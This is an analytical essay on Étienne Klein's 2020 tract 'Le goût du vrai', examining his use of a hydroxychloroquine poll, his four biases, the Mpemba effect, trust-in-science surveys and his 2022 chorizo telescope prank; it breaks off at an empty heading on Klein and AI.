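# Étienne Klein's "Le goût du vrai" and the debate on AI and truth

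## Spring 2020: the COVID-19 debates and the four biases Klein described

*Le goût du vrai* ("The taste for truth", 2020) is a 56-page essay by the French physicist Étienne Klein. He wrote it during the COVID-19 pandemic, while people were arguing about a possible cure on French television, in newspapers and on social networks. He used that dispute to defend an older claim that a free people can vote on its laws but not on what is true.

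In the spring of 2020, Klein was 62 and a research director at the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, where he headed a research laboratory on the sciences of matter. Earlier he had worked on separating isotopes with lasers and on the design of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. He taught philosophy of science at the engineering school École Centrale Paris, had published some thirty books, and presented a Saturday programme, *La Conversation scientifique*, on the public radio station France Culture. He had faced accusations of plagiarism since 2016.

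The essay is number 17 in Tracts, a series of topical booklets, priced at €3.90, that the Paris publisher Gallimard launched in 2019. The name goes back to the 1930s, when Gallimard's literary review published political pamphlets by André Gide, Thomas Mann and Jean Giono. During the lockdown of 18 March to 11 May 2020, Gallimard also posted a free "crisis tract" every day. Pröll (2020) counted 69 of them in *Subversion oder Bestätigung dominanter Krisenrhetorik?* Klein wrote number 25, dated 31 March, and called it "Je ne suis pas médecin, mais..." ("I am not a doctor, but..."), a phrase many people were using to open their remarks on the virus. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La citation du jour* reprinted a passage in which Klein wonders whether the virus will push people to "relativise our relativism" and admit that some statements are less true than others.

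### The hydroxychloroquine dispute

The drug was hydroxychloroquine, a relative of chloroquine that doctors have prescribed against malaria for decades. Didier Raoult, an infectious-disease specialist in Marseille, announced a "spectacular" effect on COVID-19. The government's spokeswoman called the trials on 24 patients "promising", according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *les essais cliniques sur la chloroquine contre le Covid-19 vont être étendus*, and the health ministry wanted them repeated on more people. Raoult had not randomly assigned patients to receive the drug, so it was hard to tell whether patients had recovered because of it or would have recovered anyway.

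*French Public Familiarity and Attitudes toward Clinical Research during the COVID-19 Pandemic* recounts that Raoult argued for hydroxychloroquine on YouTube and Twitter, and that critics responded on television and in newspapers. Philippe Douste-Blazy, a former health minister, petitioned for wider use of the drug. The French pharmacology society SFPT (2020) wanted it confined to hospitals, with cardiac monitoring, and asked doctors to enrol patients in randomised trials. The French drug bulletin Prescrire wrote that by late July the comparative trials consistently showed no benefit, and that the drug had claimed victims.

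### What the poll of 5 April measured

On 5 April, while those trials were still running, the newspaper Le Parisien published a poll on whether the drug worked. Of the respondents, 59% said yes, 20% said no and 21% said they did not know. Klein adds the first two figures, rounds the total to 80%, and concludes that the great majority claimed to know whether the drug worked before anyone did.

His conclusion rests on the difference between believing and knowing. To believe a claim is to hold it true. *Sciences, connaissance et vérité* (Sartenaer, 2021) traces the classical theory of knowledge to Plato. On this theory, knowing a claim also requires that the claim be true and that the believer be justified in believing it. Sartenaer remarks that Nostradamus may have correctly believed that Notre-Dame would burn in 2019, but he certainly did not know it. Most philosophers think the theory is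 incomplete, but it is good enough for this case. The 20% who answered "no" in April 2020 turned out to be right, but unless they had better grounds than the researchers did, they did not know the answer either.

Klein has good grounds for saying that readers could learn nothing about the drug from the poll. His premise that no study had yet concluded is slightly too strong, since Raoult had reported results, though they were too weak to settle anything. Klein has weaker grounds for inferring that the 79% who gave an answer were claiming to know.

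Ifop's *L'opinion des Français sur la chloroquine et la recherche de traitements* (2020) reports an online survey of 1,016 adults on 3 and 4 April. Ifop put this question only to the 98% who had heard of the treatment, which lowers the share of the whole sample that gave a definite answer to about 77%. The question began "D'après ce que vous en pensez", roughly "going by what you think of it", so it asked for an opinion. Someone who answered "effective" may have been reporting a conviction, a hunch, or a hope in the third week of a lockdown. In Klein's favour, about four in five respondents gave a definite answer even though "you don't know" was an option.

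A second survey from the same week suggests that many of them were unsure of their answer. COCONEL, a consortium of public health researchers, had Ifop question 1,006 people from 7 to 9 April. In COCONEL's *Confinement, masques, chloroquine, vaccin* (2020), 53% had no firm view of the treatment and another 7% had not heard of it. Only 35% thought that it worked and 6% that it did not. Ifop ran both polls, four days apart, yet the share with a definite opinion in COCONEL's was 41%, about half that in Le Parisien's. News in between could explain a little of the difference, but the likelier cause is how each questionnaire let people express doubt.

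COCONEL also asked people whether they would want the drug if they fell ill. In the whole sample, 44% said they would, while only 35% believed it worked. Some respondents were therefore willing to take the drug without being convinced that it worked, which is a defensible choice for a frightened patient and doesn't require claiming to know that it works.

Five surveys between April 2020 and June 2021 complicate Klein's picture further. In *Does the public know when a scientific controversy is over?*, Schultz, Atlani-Duault and colleagues (2022) found that a majority of respondents were uncertain throughout. Scientists had reached a consensus by the summer of 2020, but in 2021, 41.5% of respondents still thought the data insufficient to decide, and 25.2% said they did not know. Klein worried about people who were sure too early, but these results suggest that the more lasting problem was people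 remaining unsure after scientists had agreed.

### The four biases

Klein wants to point out four biases that, he says, contaminate people's freedom to believe without being noticed and amplify one another, though he does not want to restrict that freedom.

He begins with the tendency to give more credit to claims that please us than to claims that displease us. The claim that hydroxychloroquine, a cheap and familiar pill, worked against a new disease is an obvious candidate. Politics can also make a claim pleasing. Schultz and colleagues found that the odds of believing in hydroxychloroquine were about 2.5 times as high among people close to the far right as among those close to the political centre, and about 1.9 times as high on the far left. Distrust of the government could explain this correlation as easily as wishful thinking. *Stakes of Knowing the Truth* gives an explanation close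 to the title of Klein's essay, tracing support for the drug to a weaker interest in whether the claim was true, whereas most commentators would look for a lack of scientific knowledge.

The next bias is ipsedixitism, from the Latin *ipse dixit* ("he himself said it"), which treats a matter as closed once the master has spoken. Ifop's figures fit the idea loosely. In Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, the region around Raoult's Marseille, 74% of those asked called the treatment effective, compared with 59% nationally. Klein adds that the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber calls this sensitivity to authority the "guru effect", but Sperber uses the term more narrowly. *L'Effet-Gourou* (Sperber, 2009) describes readers who take obscurity for depth. Because they trust a thinker, they read an opaque sentence charitably, which raises their trust and makes them read the next one more charitably still. A reader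 alone might tire of this, but admirers in a group give one another reasons to admire the thinker and compete to find the interpretation that does the master most justice.

Raoult's message was perfectly clear, so what Sperber calls the guru effect has little to do with its appeal. Nor does Sperber treat trust in authority as a fault in itself. He trusts a doctor whose diagnoses have held up, and a pupil is right to accept a teacher's word that there is no largest prime number. This matters for Klein's case because a citizen who believed the pharmacologists in April 2020 was also taking somebody's word. A warning against *ipse dixit* does not help such a citizen judge whose word has earned trust.

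Klein's third bias is ultracrepidarianism, speaking with assurance about subjects one does not know. The word comes from a Latin saying that a cobbler should not go beyond the shoe. Its pandemic form was "I am not a doctor, but...". Klein also criticized doctors, telling Le Quotidien du Médecin that very few of those interviewed in the media allowed themselves to say "I don't know". He gives his most striking example in a lecture from the year after the essay, *La vulgarisation scientifique est-elle un échec ?* (Klein, 2021). A well-known philosopher told a full house that climate change was not caused by human activity but by a parallel universe heating the Earth's core through a wormhole, and Klein was shocked that nobody interrupted. In the same lecture he grants that scientists are competent only in and around their own field, and that a physicist would struggle to explain a messenger-RNA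 vaccine on the spot. Klein is himself a physicist writing about an epidemic, but he mostly follows his own rule by discussing what counts as evidence and leaving judgments about the drug to others.

The last bias is trust in intuition and common sense. Klein draws on the philosopher Gaston Bachelard, for whom doing science meant "thinking against one's brain", that is, testing the ideas that seem too obvious to need a test. Klein gives three examples from physics.

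Two of them are textbook results. The first is that gravity alone makes heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate. The pull on a body grows in proportion to its mass, but so does its resistance to acceleration, so the mass cancels out. A pétanque ball lands before a dead leaf because air slows the leaf more. The second is that a moving body never stops if no force acts on it. A bicycle stops after the rider quits pedalling because friction and air resistance slow it down.

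### Does hot water freeze first?

The remaining example is that cold water does "not always" freeze faster than hot, even though hot water must first become cold. Physicists call the reversal the Mpemba effect, after Erasto Mpemba, a Tanzanian schoolboy who brought it back to their attention in the 1960s. Physicists still dispute the effect, although Jeng's *Hot water can freeze faster than cold?!?* traces reports of it back to Aristotle.

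Burridge and Linden (2016), in *Questioning the Mpemba effect*, cooled water under controlled conditions and concluded, "somewhat sadly", that there was no evidence for any meaningful effect. However, they tested how fast water cools rather than when it freezes. Water can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a first speck of ice, a nucleus, forms in it. Katz (2017), in *Reply to Burridge & Linden*, maintained that hot water may still freeze sooner.

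Later work mostly concerns that speck of ice. *Pathological Water Science* (2020) describes experiments by Brownridge in which the hot vial froze first only when the cold one had cooled further below zero before freezing. Each vial had its own spot where ice starts, so the two were never identical. Burridge returned to the question with a colleague, Hallstadius, and this time included freezing. According to the review *Speedups in nonequilibrium thermal relaxation* (2025), they saw a kind of Mpemba effect only when the hot water was in rough-walled containers.

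Klimov and Finkelstein (2025), in *The Mpemba Effect in Pure Water Has a Stochastic Origin*, put numbers on the role of chance. They cooled samples from 20 °C and from 70 °C side by side. The hot ones always lagged, by roughly 500 to 1,000 seconds. The waiting time for a first ice nucleus, though, depends steeply on temperature. They estimate it as

t ≈ (τ/N) · exp(T\*/(T₀ − T))

where T₀ − T is the number of degrees below freezing, N the number of water molecules at the surface where ice can start, τ the time one molecule takes to attach to ice, and T\* a constant of about 400 degrees. For a small test tube this gives minutes at 7 degrees below zero, weeks at 6 and ages at 5. In a freezer just barely cold enough, the moment of freezing is therefore a lottery whose spread exceeds the hot sample's delay, and hot water won in about a third of cases. With the freezer below −8 °C it never won.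 Klimov and Finkelstein (2026), in *Accidental Origin of the Mpemba Effect in Freezing*, accordingly call the effect real but accidental.

*Unraveling Specific Conditions for a Repeatable Mpemba Effect* (2025) reports that in a freezer saturated with ice-nucleating agents, the hotter of two cups froze faster and to a greater depth, especially when the initial temperature difference was large. Because these agents make it easy for ice to start forming, luck in nucleation seems a poor explanation for the result.

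All of this is consistent with Klein's "not always". But the example fits poorly with falling bodies and inertia, because it is still a research question, while physicists settled those centuries ago. It is also a poor argument against common sense, because hot water does take longer to get cold, as far as Burridge and Linden could tell. The only mistake is to assume that water freezes as soon as it is cold enough.

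### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In interviews and lectures, Klein describes the overconfidence of 2020 as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the 2021 lecture, he calls the effect a double paradox: people must be competent to measure their own incompetence, and ignorance makes them surer of themselves than knowledge does.

The name comes from the American psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who published *Unskilled and Unaware of It* in 1999. In four studies, they tested Cornell University students on humour, logic or grammar and asked them to estimate how they ranked against their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. The best students somewhat underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning concluded that people need the same skills to do well as to recognise when they have done well. In the last study, a short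 lesson in logic led weak scorers to lower their estimates.

Critics answered that much of this pattern would appear even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging themselves. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile by definition, and the top quarter about the 88th. If everyone guessed the 65th, the bottom quarter would overestimate their rank by about 53 points and the top quarter would underestimate theirs by about 23, which is very similar to the published graph. People need only rate themselves a little above average and judge their own rank poorly to produce this pattern. Chance adds to it, since some people score at the bottom through bad luck on the day. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared self-estimates with intelligence test scores in 929 people, using methods meant to avoid this artefact, and found little of the effect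 left.

Klein's first paradox fairly summarises what Kruger and Dunning argued. His second goes beyond their data, in which the weakest students overrated themselves but did not rate themselves above the best ones. He also told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the pandemic had made the effect visible, as people learned how complicated the matter was and grew humbler. Arrogance of tone is hard to measure, but firmness of opinion is easier, and on hydroxychloroquine it hardly changed. In the surveys that Schultz and colleagues analysed, 41% held a definite view in April 2020 and 35% in June 2021. The views themselves changed more, with belief in the drug falling from 35% to 14% and disbelief rising from 6% to 21%.

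## 2020 to 2022: the essay's case for scientific truth and how it was received

Klein traces the essay to two things he read within a day of each other. On the evening of 4 April 2020 he read a text by the Scottish philosopher David Hume about what a sovereign people cannot decide. The next morning he opened a newspaper and found the poll on hydroxychloroquine. Klein told this story in November 2021 at the Institut Diderot, a Paris think tank, while answering questions after his lecture on popular science. Written out in steps, the argument he drew from Hume is this:

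1. What is true does not depend on how many people believe it.
2. A free people is sovereign and makes its own laws, but its vote cannot change what is true.
3. Scientific claims are therefore not for voters to decide.
4. Citizens keep an absolute right to ask questions, investigate, give opinions and challenge researchers and governments, and they are owed the most honest answer possible.
5. Having an opinion about a scientific claim is still different from knowing whether it is right.
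6. Truth does not depend on those in power either. When they lie or make a mistake, a citizen can appeal to the truth against them.

Conclusion: this limit on the people's sovereignty protects individual freedom, at least in a democracy.

Steps 4 to 6 and the conclusion closely follow the wording of Klein's essay, in which he remarks that Newton, Darwin and Einstein were not dictators in waiting. The publisher's summary of Klein's booklet includes steps 2 and 3 and attributes them to Enlightenment philosophy.

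For step 1, Klein mentions only "the independence of scientific truth" and Hume's name in the essay. He gave the example in the 2021 debate, saying that if a large majority decided that the Sun circles the Earth, the Earth would go on circling the Sun. Hume made a very similar point in his essay "The Sceptic" (1742), but he was contrasting truth with beauty, which he thought does depend on the observer. He doesn't discuss votes or sovereignty in that passage, so the political half of the argument needs separate support.

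The example is awkward for Klein. Earlier in the same lecture, he had said that "the Earth goes round the Sun" is no longer quite exact, because general relativity gives the Sun no special status as a point of reference. He concluded that Copernicus and Galileo had correctly answered a well-posed question, and that physicists have since changed how it should be posed. So physicists can revise the question even though a majority of voters cannot change the answer.

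Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, partly because they are such weak claims. Hardly anyone who answered the poll can have thought that a majority would make the drug work. People do disagree about who gets to say that a claim is established. Klein argues that scientists should call something true only after an open debate between opponents, leading if possible to a consensus. Like a poll majority, a consensus is a matter of what people think, even if those people have studied the evidence, and it can be wrong.

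Step 6 is weaker, because the truth can protect people only if they can find it out. André Comte-Sponville, the philosopher who directs the Institut Diderot, writes in his preface to the lecture that dictators can do nothing against the truth but can do a lot against people's knowledge of it. The protection comes from things like published trial data, independent laboratories and a free press, which is presumably why Klein adds "at least in a democracy". People who are wrong can also use step 6. Someone who believed in hydroxychloroquine and thought the health ministry was lying would have appealed to the truth with as much conviction as the pharmacologists.

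### Why experts should not govern

Comte-Sponville agrees that a vote cannot decide what is true. He says it would be absurd to vote on the date of the storming of the Bastille, because the date is known, and pointless to vote on whether thinking beings live beyond the solar system, because nobody knows the answer. He adds that elections depend on facts that nobody voted for, since someone has to count the ballots and arithmetic has to be right.

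Comte-Sponville then sets a second limit, on experts. They know more than other people about their subject, but this gives them no political power. He quotes Thomas Hobbes, for whom authority and not truth makes the law, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré, for whom scientific statements are always in the indicative and never in the imperative. "Smoking kills" is in the indicative and true as a statistical claim, but the people's representatives must still decide whether to ban tobacco. "Stay at home!", the slogan of the first lockdown, is in the imperative. The government had scientific data to support the order, but issuing it was a political decision. Comte-Sponville writes that no science will ever settle the choice between health and freedom.

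Klein holds the same view as this preface, though he was answering the audience. In an interview in *Éduquer à l'esprit critique* (Gaudot and Klein, 2022), the historian Edouard Gaudot asked him whether scientists could be entrusted with government. Klein said no, because people can learn from biology how to make a genetically modified organism, but not whether they should. At the Institut Diderot he treated 5G mobile networks in the same way. He thought it legitimate to examine their effects on health and energy use, but for him the main questions were about how digital technology would change the way people live together. He did not know how to organise a debate on these questions. France had held a national debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, and he agreed with those who called it a fiasco, because it never reached real argument.

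In practice, facts and decisions are hard to separate. A contributor to *Vérités scientifiques et monde commun* (2021), published by France's Human Rights League (LDH), asked how much credit scientists' word deserves when others use its authority to impose an "ultraliberal and techno-industrial" society. One example was President Macron's speech of September 2020, in which he promoted 5G by contrasting progress with the "Amish model". This gives people a reason to distrust a factual claim they might otherwise accept, if they expect someone to use it to end debate on a political question, though it is not an objection to Klein's six steps.

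### Science and research

Comte-Sponville says that experts usually disagree when people question them because the questions are about the future, about what to do, or about research more than science. He takes the contrast between science and research from Klein, who explained it at length in the lecture. Klein says a researcher has to be able to say both "we know that" and "we wonder whether". Science is what comes after "we know that", such as that the Earth is round, atoms exist, the observable universe is expanding, and animal species evolve. There is no reason to reopen these answers "until further notice", and doing so would take extremely solid arguments. Doubt belongs in research, which deals with what comes after "we wonder whether", such as what happened to the antimatter of the early universe or whether there is life elsewhere.

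Klein argues that French television confused science with research. At the start of the epidemic, the invited experts mostly answered, correctly, that they did not know. People who claimed to know then took their place. Viewers saw a constant fight and could easily conclude that scientists never agree. They also heard scientists claim certainty one moment and praise systematic doubt the next, which sounds contradictory to anyone who does not realise that the certainty and the doubt concern different questions.

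Klein would have used the airtime to teach: what a randomised trial is, how a correlation differs from a cause, how an exponential grows. When he asked his neighbours what it means for a vaccine to be 95% effective, they all thought it would eliminate 95% of the viruses that entered their bodies. It actually means that if 100 people fall ill in an unvaccinated group, about 5 do in a vaccinated group of the same size and exposure. Hydroxychloroquine would have been a good lesson too. Klein says that 98% of patients were recovering without treatment. At that rate, 23 or 24 patients out of 24 would recover without the drug, so a small trial in which most patients recover shows very little about whether the drug works.

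Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters. *An anchor in troubled times* analysed surveys from April and November 2020 and found that people who saw controversy among scientists as part of scientific progress tended to trust science more. This is a correlation, and people who already trust science may view its controversies more favourably.

The distinction is easiest to apply when research ends on a known date. Klein's example is the Higgs boson, whose existence physicists debated from 1964 until researchers at CERN detected it in 2012. Medical questions tend to close more gradually. The question of hydroxychloroquine passed from research to science within a few months of 2020, and a year later many people in France had not noticed. Luc Perino, a doctor in the Diderot audience, added that people come to quantum physics without preconceptions, whereas everyone has some experience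 of illness, and that health also attracts commercial and political interests. Klein agreed. Even a viewer who fully understood his distinction would have needed someone to tell them, in July 2020, whether the question of the drug now belonged to research or to science.

### When to take an expert's word

That someone would have been an expert, and Klein warns against believing a claim just because a person with authority made it. But he admitted to the Diderot audience that when he has a few minutes on air to describe a discovery, he has no time to explain how anyone found it out, so his listeners can only take what he says as an argument from authority. French people know that the Earth is round, but very few can say how anyone came to know it, and Klein thinks those who can't end up treating the knowledge almost as a belief. He told Gaudot that we accept some scientific knowledge simply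 because we trust those who passed it on to us.

By that standard nearly everybody's knowledge is close to belief, including that of a physicist who gets vaccinated. Klein's remedy, which he once proposed with the philosopher and former minister Luc Ferry, is to teach the true history of one discovery every year from nursery school to university, with no marks. Pupils would learn what the arguments were and why nearly everyone came to agree. The idea is attractive and would show them what a good reason for a scientific claim looks like, but no one could take such a course for every new drug.

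Klein gives a better answer in the same lecture. He says that scientists are as prejudiced as anyone else, and that if the objectivity of science depended on each scientist's impartiality, "we should say goodbye to it". It depends instead on a collective method in which researchers submit their results to competent critics before announcing them. He praises Angela Merkel for saying "the scientists tell us" instead of naming one of them. In *Our desire for truthfulness makes us suspicious of institutions*, an interview about the pandemic, he asks researchers to say "we" more often than "I" when they pass on knowledge. It is therefore ipsedixitism for a layperson to accept a claim because Professor Raoult made it, but not to accept one because many researchers tried to refute it and failed.

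Laypeople still have to judge whether that criticism has taken place. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things they can look at: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, what credentials the experts have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. He warned that agreement is weak evidence if the experts are only repeating one another. In April 2020 these signs conflicted. Raoult had excellent credentials, but the French pharmacology society and others wanted randomised trials first. The argument was the best guide, because people could follow the objection to Raoult's trial without medical training.

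If the signs still conflict after such a check, the right answer to "does it work?" is "I don't know". Klein says caution and humility should prevail in grey areas. This is sound advice on what to assert, but it is less useful to a doctor with a sick patient, or to a minister, who must act before the answer is known. The pharmacologists' call to enrol patients in trials offered a practical way to treat people while gathering evidence. How much risk to accept in the meantime is one of the questions Comte-Sponville leaves to citizens.

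### Truth and truthfulness

When asked in 2021 why scientific culture had declined, Klein turned to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, whose last book appeared in French as *Vérité et véracité* (Williams, 2006). The book gives separate chapters to sincerity and accuracy, the two sides of truthfulness, which is a quality of people, whereas truth is a property of claims.

The paradox Klein takes from him begins with a healthy attitude. Educated people don't want to be fooled, so they look for hidden motives behind what officials, companies and experts tell them. They often find some, because institutions are imperfect. The habit spreads until they question whether any claim they meet is merely temporary, cultural or convenient for somebody. The desire for truthfulness has then weakened belief in truth, although without truth there would be nothing to be truthful about. Klein says that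 this desire and doubt about truth ought to exclude each other, but that in practice the first strengthens the second.

Flat-earthers and creationists also claim to practise critical thinking, which Klein compares to cholesterol because both have a good kind and a bad kind. The good kind of critical thinking makes people test their own ideas, he says, and the bad kind lets them dismiss ideas they dislike.

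Klein describes a familiar kind of argument well, but he moves too quickly from distrust of speakers to distrust of truth. In his own anecdote, nobody suspects him of bias when he talks about the Higgs boson, but when he talks about radioactivity, people think his employer, the atomic energy commission, influences him. Those listeners still believe that there are facts about radioactivity, but they think an employee of the commission might have a motive to slant them. That worry is reasonable, and it is one of Goldman's five checks. Perona (2021) similarly reports in *Les Français et la science* that a very large majority of French people trusted the good intentions of public researchers, yet nearly a third did not trust them to be open about who funds them.

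International data also make a general loss of belief in truth look unlikely. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Three quarters agreed that the methods of science are the best way to tell true claims from false ones, but 57% thought that most scientists are honest, and only 42% thought that scientists pay attention to other people's views. The last figure is relevant to step 4 of Klein's argument, the right to an honest answer, because many people seem to doubt that scientists are listening.

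### Did trust in scientists fall only in France?

To support his diagnosis, Klein told Gaudot in 2022 that trust in science had stayed very high in every European country except France, where it had lost 20 points in 18 months. His source, the French Council of Economic Analysis' October 2021 report *The French in the Time of Covid-19*, supports his main claim. It describes a drop of 20 percentage points in France, more than in any other country studied. A note to one of its graphs gives more exact figures of 87.2% in March 2020 and 70.4% in December, a drop of about 17 points in nine months, half the time Klein gives.

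Trust also fell sharply in Italy and the United States, according to Algan, Cohen and colleagues (2021), who analysed the same data in *Confiance dans les scientifiques par temps de crise*. The Council's report adds Brazil to these countries. The data come from a survey of 12 countries, seven of them European, that researchers repeated four times in 2020.

Klein also said that France was the exception whether one took the question to mean trust in what scientists say, in science as a method, or in its power to solve problems. The survey cannot support this, because it asked only "To what extent do you trust scientists?" Another French survey from the same autumn did ask about science, and its results were much less alarming. Science and You's *Les Français et la science 2021* (2021), a press summary of that survey, puts trust in science at 84%, compared with 87% to 89% in earlier rounds,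 and calls this level high and stable. Bauer, Dubois and Hervois (2021) wrote up the survey under the same title. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plus de 9 Français sur 10 font confiance aux médecins* reports that interviewers questioned about 3,000 people between 28 October and 7 November 2020, and that 83% trusted scientists and academics to tell the truth about the coronavirus.

Differences in wording probably explain part of the wide gap between 83% and 70% a few weeks later. Algan and colleagues note that "scientists" in their survey meant members of scientific councils and people working in scientific institutions, so respondents may have been thinking of the government's advisers. Both surveys still show some decline, and the larger decline depends on the question about scientists.

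Trust in scientists was also not unusually low in France by European standards at the end of 2020. *Outsciencing the scientists* reports a survey of seven countries that December, in which the odds that a respondent trusted scientists were about a fifth lower in Germany than in France, lower still in Ukraine, and higher in Belgium, Italy and Sweden. The 68-country study later found moderately high trust overall, with an average of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 and no country with low trust. Because it measured trust only once, after the pandemic's worst years, it cannot show whether trust had fallen in 2020, but it is evidence against a worldwide collapse.

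Klein's hypothesis is that trust declined in France because the public confused science with research. Algan and colleagues report a finding that fits his account of Williams better. In the countries where trust fell, a substantial and growing share of people thought that scientists were likely to hide information. In a December 2020 experiment, the team also asked people whether they would wear a mask at home if a particular authority recommended it. A recommendation from the World Health Organization or from Nobel laureates in medicine raised willingness by more than 10 points on average across the countries, but had no effect in France. On this unusual request, at least, French respondents were less inclined to follow prominent authorities than most others were.

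Klein's remedy is more and better scientific education, but the evidence for it is mixed. Algan and colleagues found that trust held up best in countries whose pupils score highest in science on the international PISA tests, though with so few countries compared, the result may reflect many other differences between them. Among individuals, Cologna and colleagues found that a university education was associated with only very slightly higher trust, with little or no credible evidence of a link in most countries.

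### Later readers

Claudine Tiercelin, who holds the chair of metaphysics and philosophy of knowledge at the Collège de France, published *Post-vérité, ou le dégoût du vrai* ("Post-truth, or the disgust for truth") in 2023. The subtitle reads like the reverse of Klein's title. Wyrzykowski's review, *Une question de goût, ou la réalité retrouvée* (2024), shows how much the two books have in common. Tiercelin too insists that knowledge requires justification, complains that the media prefer controversy to truth, and cites the Dunning-Kruger effect. But she devotes more effort to philosophical opponents, among them the French theorists of the 1960s and 1970s and the American pragmatist Richard Rorty. She also separates truth from whatever people currently hold to be true, a distinction that would have made Klein's step 1 clearer. For her, truth is a platitude, since "it is true that grass is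 green" says no more than "grass is green", but a serious one, because it guides every inquiry.

Klein and Tiercelin disagree about values. Klein told Gaudot that the worth of a value depends on who is judging it, so he leaves the choice of what to do with knowledge to citizens. Tiercelin rejects ethical relativism and holds that some value judgements can be as hard as facts. If she is right, a majority can be mistaken about what it ought to do, just as it can be mistaken about a drug. Voting may still be the best way to decide, but the absence of a right answer could not be the reason.

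In 2025–2026 a teacher gave first-year science students the passage from Klein's booklet on the poll, the four biases and Hume as a text for a *colle*, one of the regular oral tests in France's preparatory classes. These classes train students for the entrance examinations of the engineering schools and other *grandes écoles*. Gallimard's e-book, Klein (2025), is dated 17 December 2025. Its listing includes a different print barcode from the 2020 booklet's, which suggests that Gallimard also reissued the essay on paper.

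## 2022 to 2026: from a false telescope image to generative AI

On Sunday 31 July 2022, Klein posted on Twitter a picture of a slice of chorizo, which looked like a red disc with bright patches on a black background. He told his more than 91,000 followers that it was Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun, as seen by the James Webb Space Telescope, and marvelled at the level of detail. The Local's *French astronomer apologises for 'planet' photo that was really . . . chorizo* (2022) reproduces the dated tweet, and KSL's *Top scientist admits 'space telescope image' was actually a slice of chorizo*, a reprint of a CNN article, gives the follower count.

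Klein then added that, according to contemporary cosmology, Spanish charcuterie exists only on Earth. Some people still took the picture for a star, so he explained in another tweet that it was a joke, and that people should learn to distrust arguments from authority as much as images that seem to speak for themselves. On Wednesday 3 August he apologised to anyone the prank had shocked, and posted a real Webb image of the Cartwheel galaxy. The chorizo tweet drew 21,000 likes and nearly 7,000 retweets, and media in more than 60 countries covered it, according to The Connexion's interview with Klein soon afterwards, *‘Stupidity and provocation are trendier than well-articulated thought’*.

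### A lesson or false news?

Klein told The Connexion that he had wanted to fool people using his scientific authority, and that the message was to check the source no matter who published it. He thinks a prank differs from fake news because it leaves room for critical thinking and teaches people to spot the real thing. He didn't mock those he had fooled, since images had fooled him too. Boing Boing's *Famous French physicist's photo of Proxima Centauri was a slice of pork* (2022) quotes him telling HuffPost France that this was his first joke on a network where people followed him as a scientific authority, and that the picture would have done less well if he hadn't mentioned the telescope.

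Daily Hive's *Scientist embarrassed after deep space image of "star" turns out to be* quotes two of Klein's critics. One wrote that trusting scientists is the only protection against manipulators, and that many people had seen the first tweet but not the correction. The other wrote that Klein's name was a guarantee, so checking seemed unnecessary. Klein said that American sociologists had asked the CEA for his resignation and that CNN had called the tweet fake news and accused him of fraud. The CNN article reprinted by KSL uses the words "joke", "prank" and "hoax".

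The complaint about the correction is the most damaging. People learn from a prank only if they find out it was one, and Twitter users can share a tweet without the replies beneath it. Klein could have put the line about charcuterie in the first tweet.

His advice to check the source is sound, and it would have worked here, because the space agencies publish Webb's images themselves. Someone who knew some optics could have recognised the image as false without checking the source. Proxima Centauri is about 210,000 km across and 40 trillion km away, so it covers an angle of about 5 billionths of a radian. Webb's mirror is 6.5 metres wide, and at a wavelength of 2 micrometres it can't separate details less than about 300 billionths of a radian apart, so the star can only appear as a point. Few of Klein's followers could have made that calculation, so most people have to rely on the source.

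### Peter Coles's earlier tweet

Many journalists who repeated this lesson did not check where the picture came from. Peter Coles, a theoretical astrophysicist at Maynooth University in Ireland, had tweeted it on 30 July with the caption "Those JWST images just get better and better". Physics World's staff apologised for missing this in their article *Babies have an innate understanding of symmetry, we fall foul of chorizogate*.

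In *What's the French for Schadenfreude?*, Coles, who blogs as telescoper (2026), recalls that his own tweet got more than 5,000 likes and that most people saw the joke at once. In 2022 he wrote that readers might consider Klein's version plagiarism, but that he wasn't really bothered, though credit would have been courteous. The picture wasn't his either, and he didn't remember where he had found it. A reader commenting on *The Dark Side of ChorizoGate* (telescoper, 2022) traced it to a 2018 upload on the image site Imgur. If that is right, Physics World was wrong to report that the slice came from Klein's fridge.

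Klein posted an identical picture with the same joke a day later, so he probably copied the earlier post, though he could have found both somewhere else. He said in his apology that the prank had "nothing original about it", and told The Connexion that chorizo pictures are a common joke among scientists. He didn't say in either remark where he got this one, though he wanted his followers to ask where pictures come from.

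### Post-truth and "bullshit"

In the same interview, Klein explained what he means by post-truth, a condition of public debate in which facts count for less than feeling or loyalty. He credits the word to "Stojan Tézich", a Serbian immigrant to the United States who realised, at the time of the Gulf War, that people there would rather their government shield them from the facts than tell them. Klein is referring to the playwright Steve Tesich, who wrote in the American magazine The Nation in 1992 that his fellow citizens had freely chosen to live in a post-truth world.

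Klein then says that Donald Trump talks "bullshit" rather than lying. A liar knows the truth and conceals it, whereas Trump, in Klein's view, understands nothing of what he says and only wants to appeal to voters. The distinction comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* appeared in 1986 and became a bestselling book in 2005. For Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether his words are true as long as they have the effect he wants. Frankfurt considered the bullshitter the greater enemy of truth, because bullshitting wears away a person's interest in how things are.

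Klein's version differs a little from Frankfurt's, since he stresses Trump's ignorance. In Frankfurt's account, someone who knows a subject thoroughly can still bullshit about it, and bullshit can be true. But Frankfurt also thought that people can hardly avoid bullshit when circumstances make them talk about things they don't know, which is close to what Klein calls ultracrepidarianism. Klein's chorizo tweet was a deliberate falsehood that he meant to expose, not bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because he knew that the picture did not show a star.

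Klein was less gloomy about post-truth than his vocabulary suggests. He said that opponents of vaccination can look like a majority on social media but do badly in elections. He was also sceptical of surveys in which 17% of French people say they believe the Earth is flat, because he had met hardly any such people apart from one neighbour. However, he had taken the Le Parisien poll on hydroxychloroquine at face value.

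### What Klein said about AI

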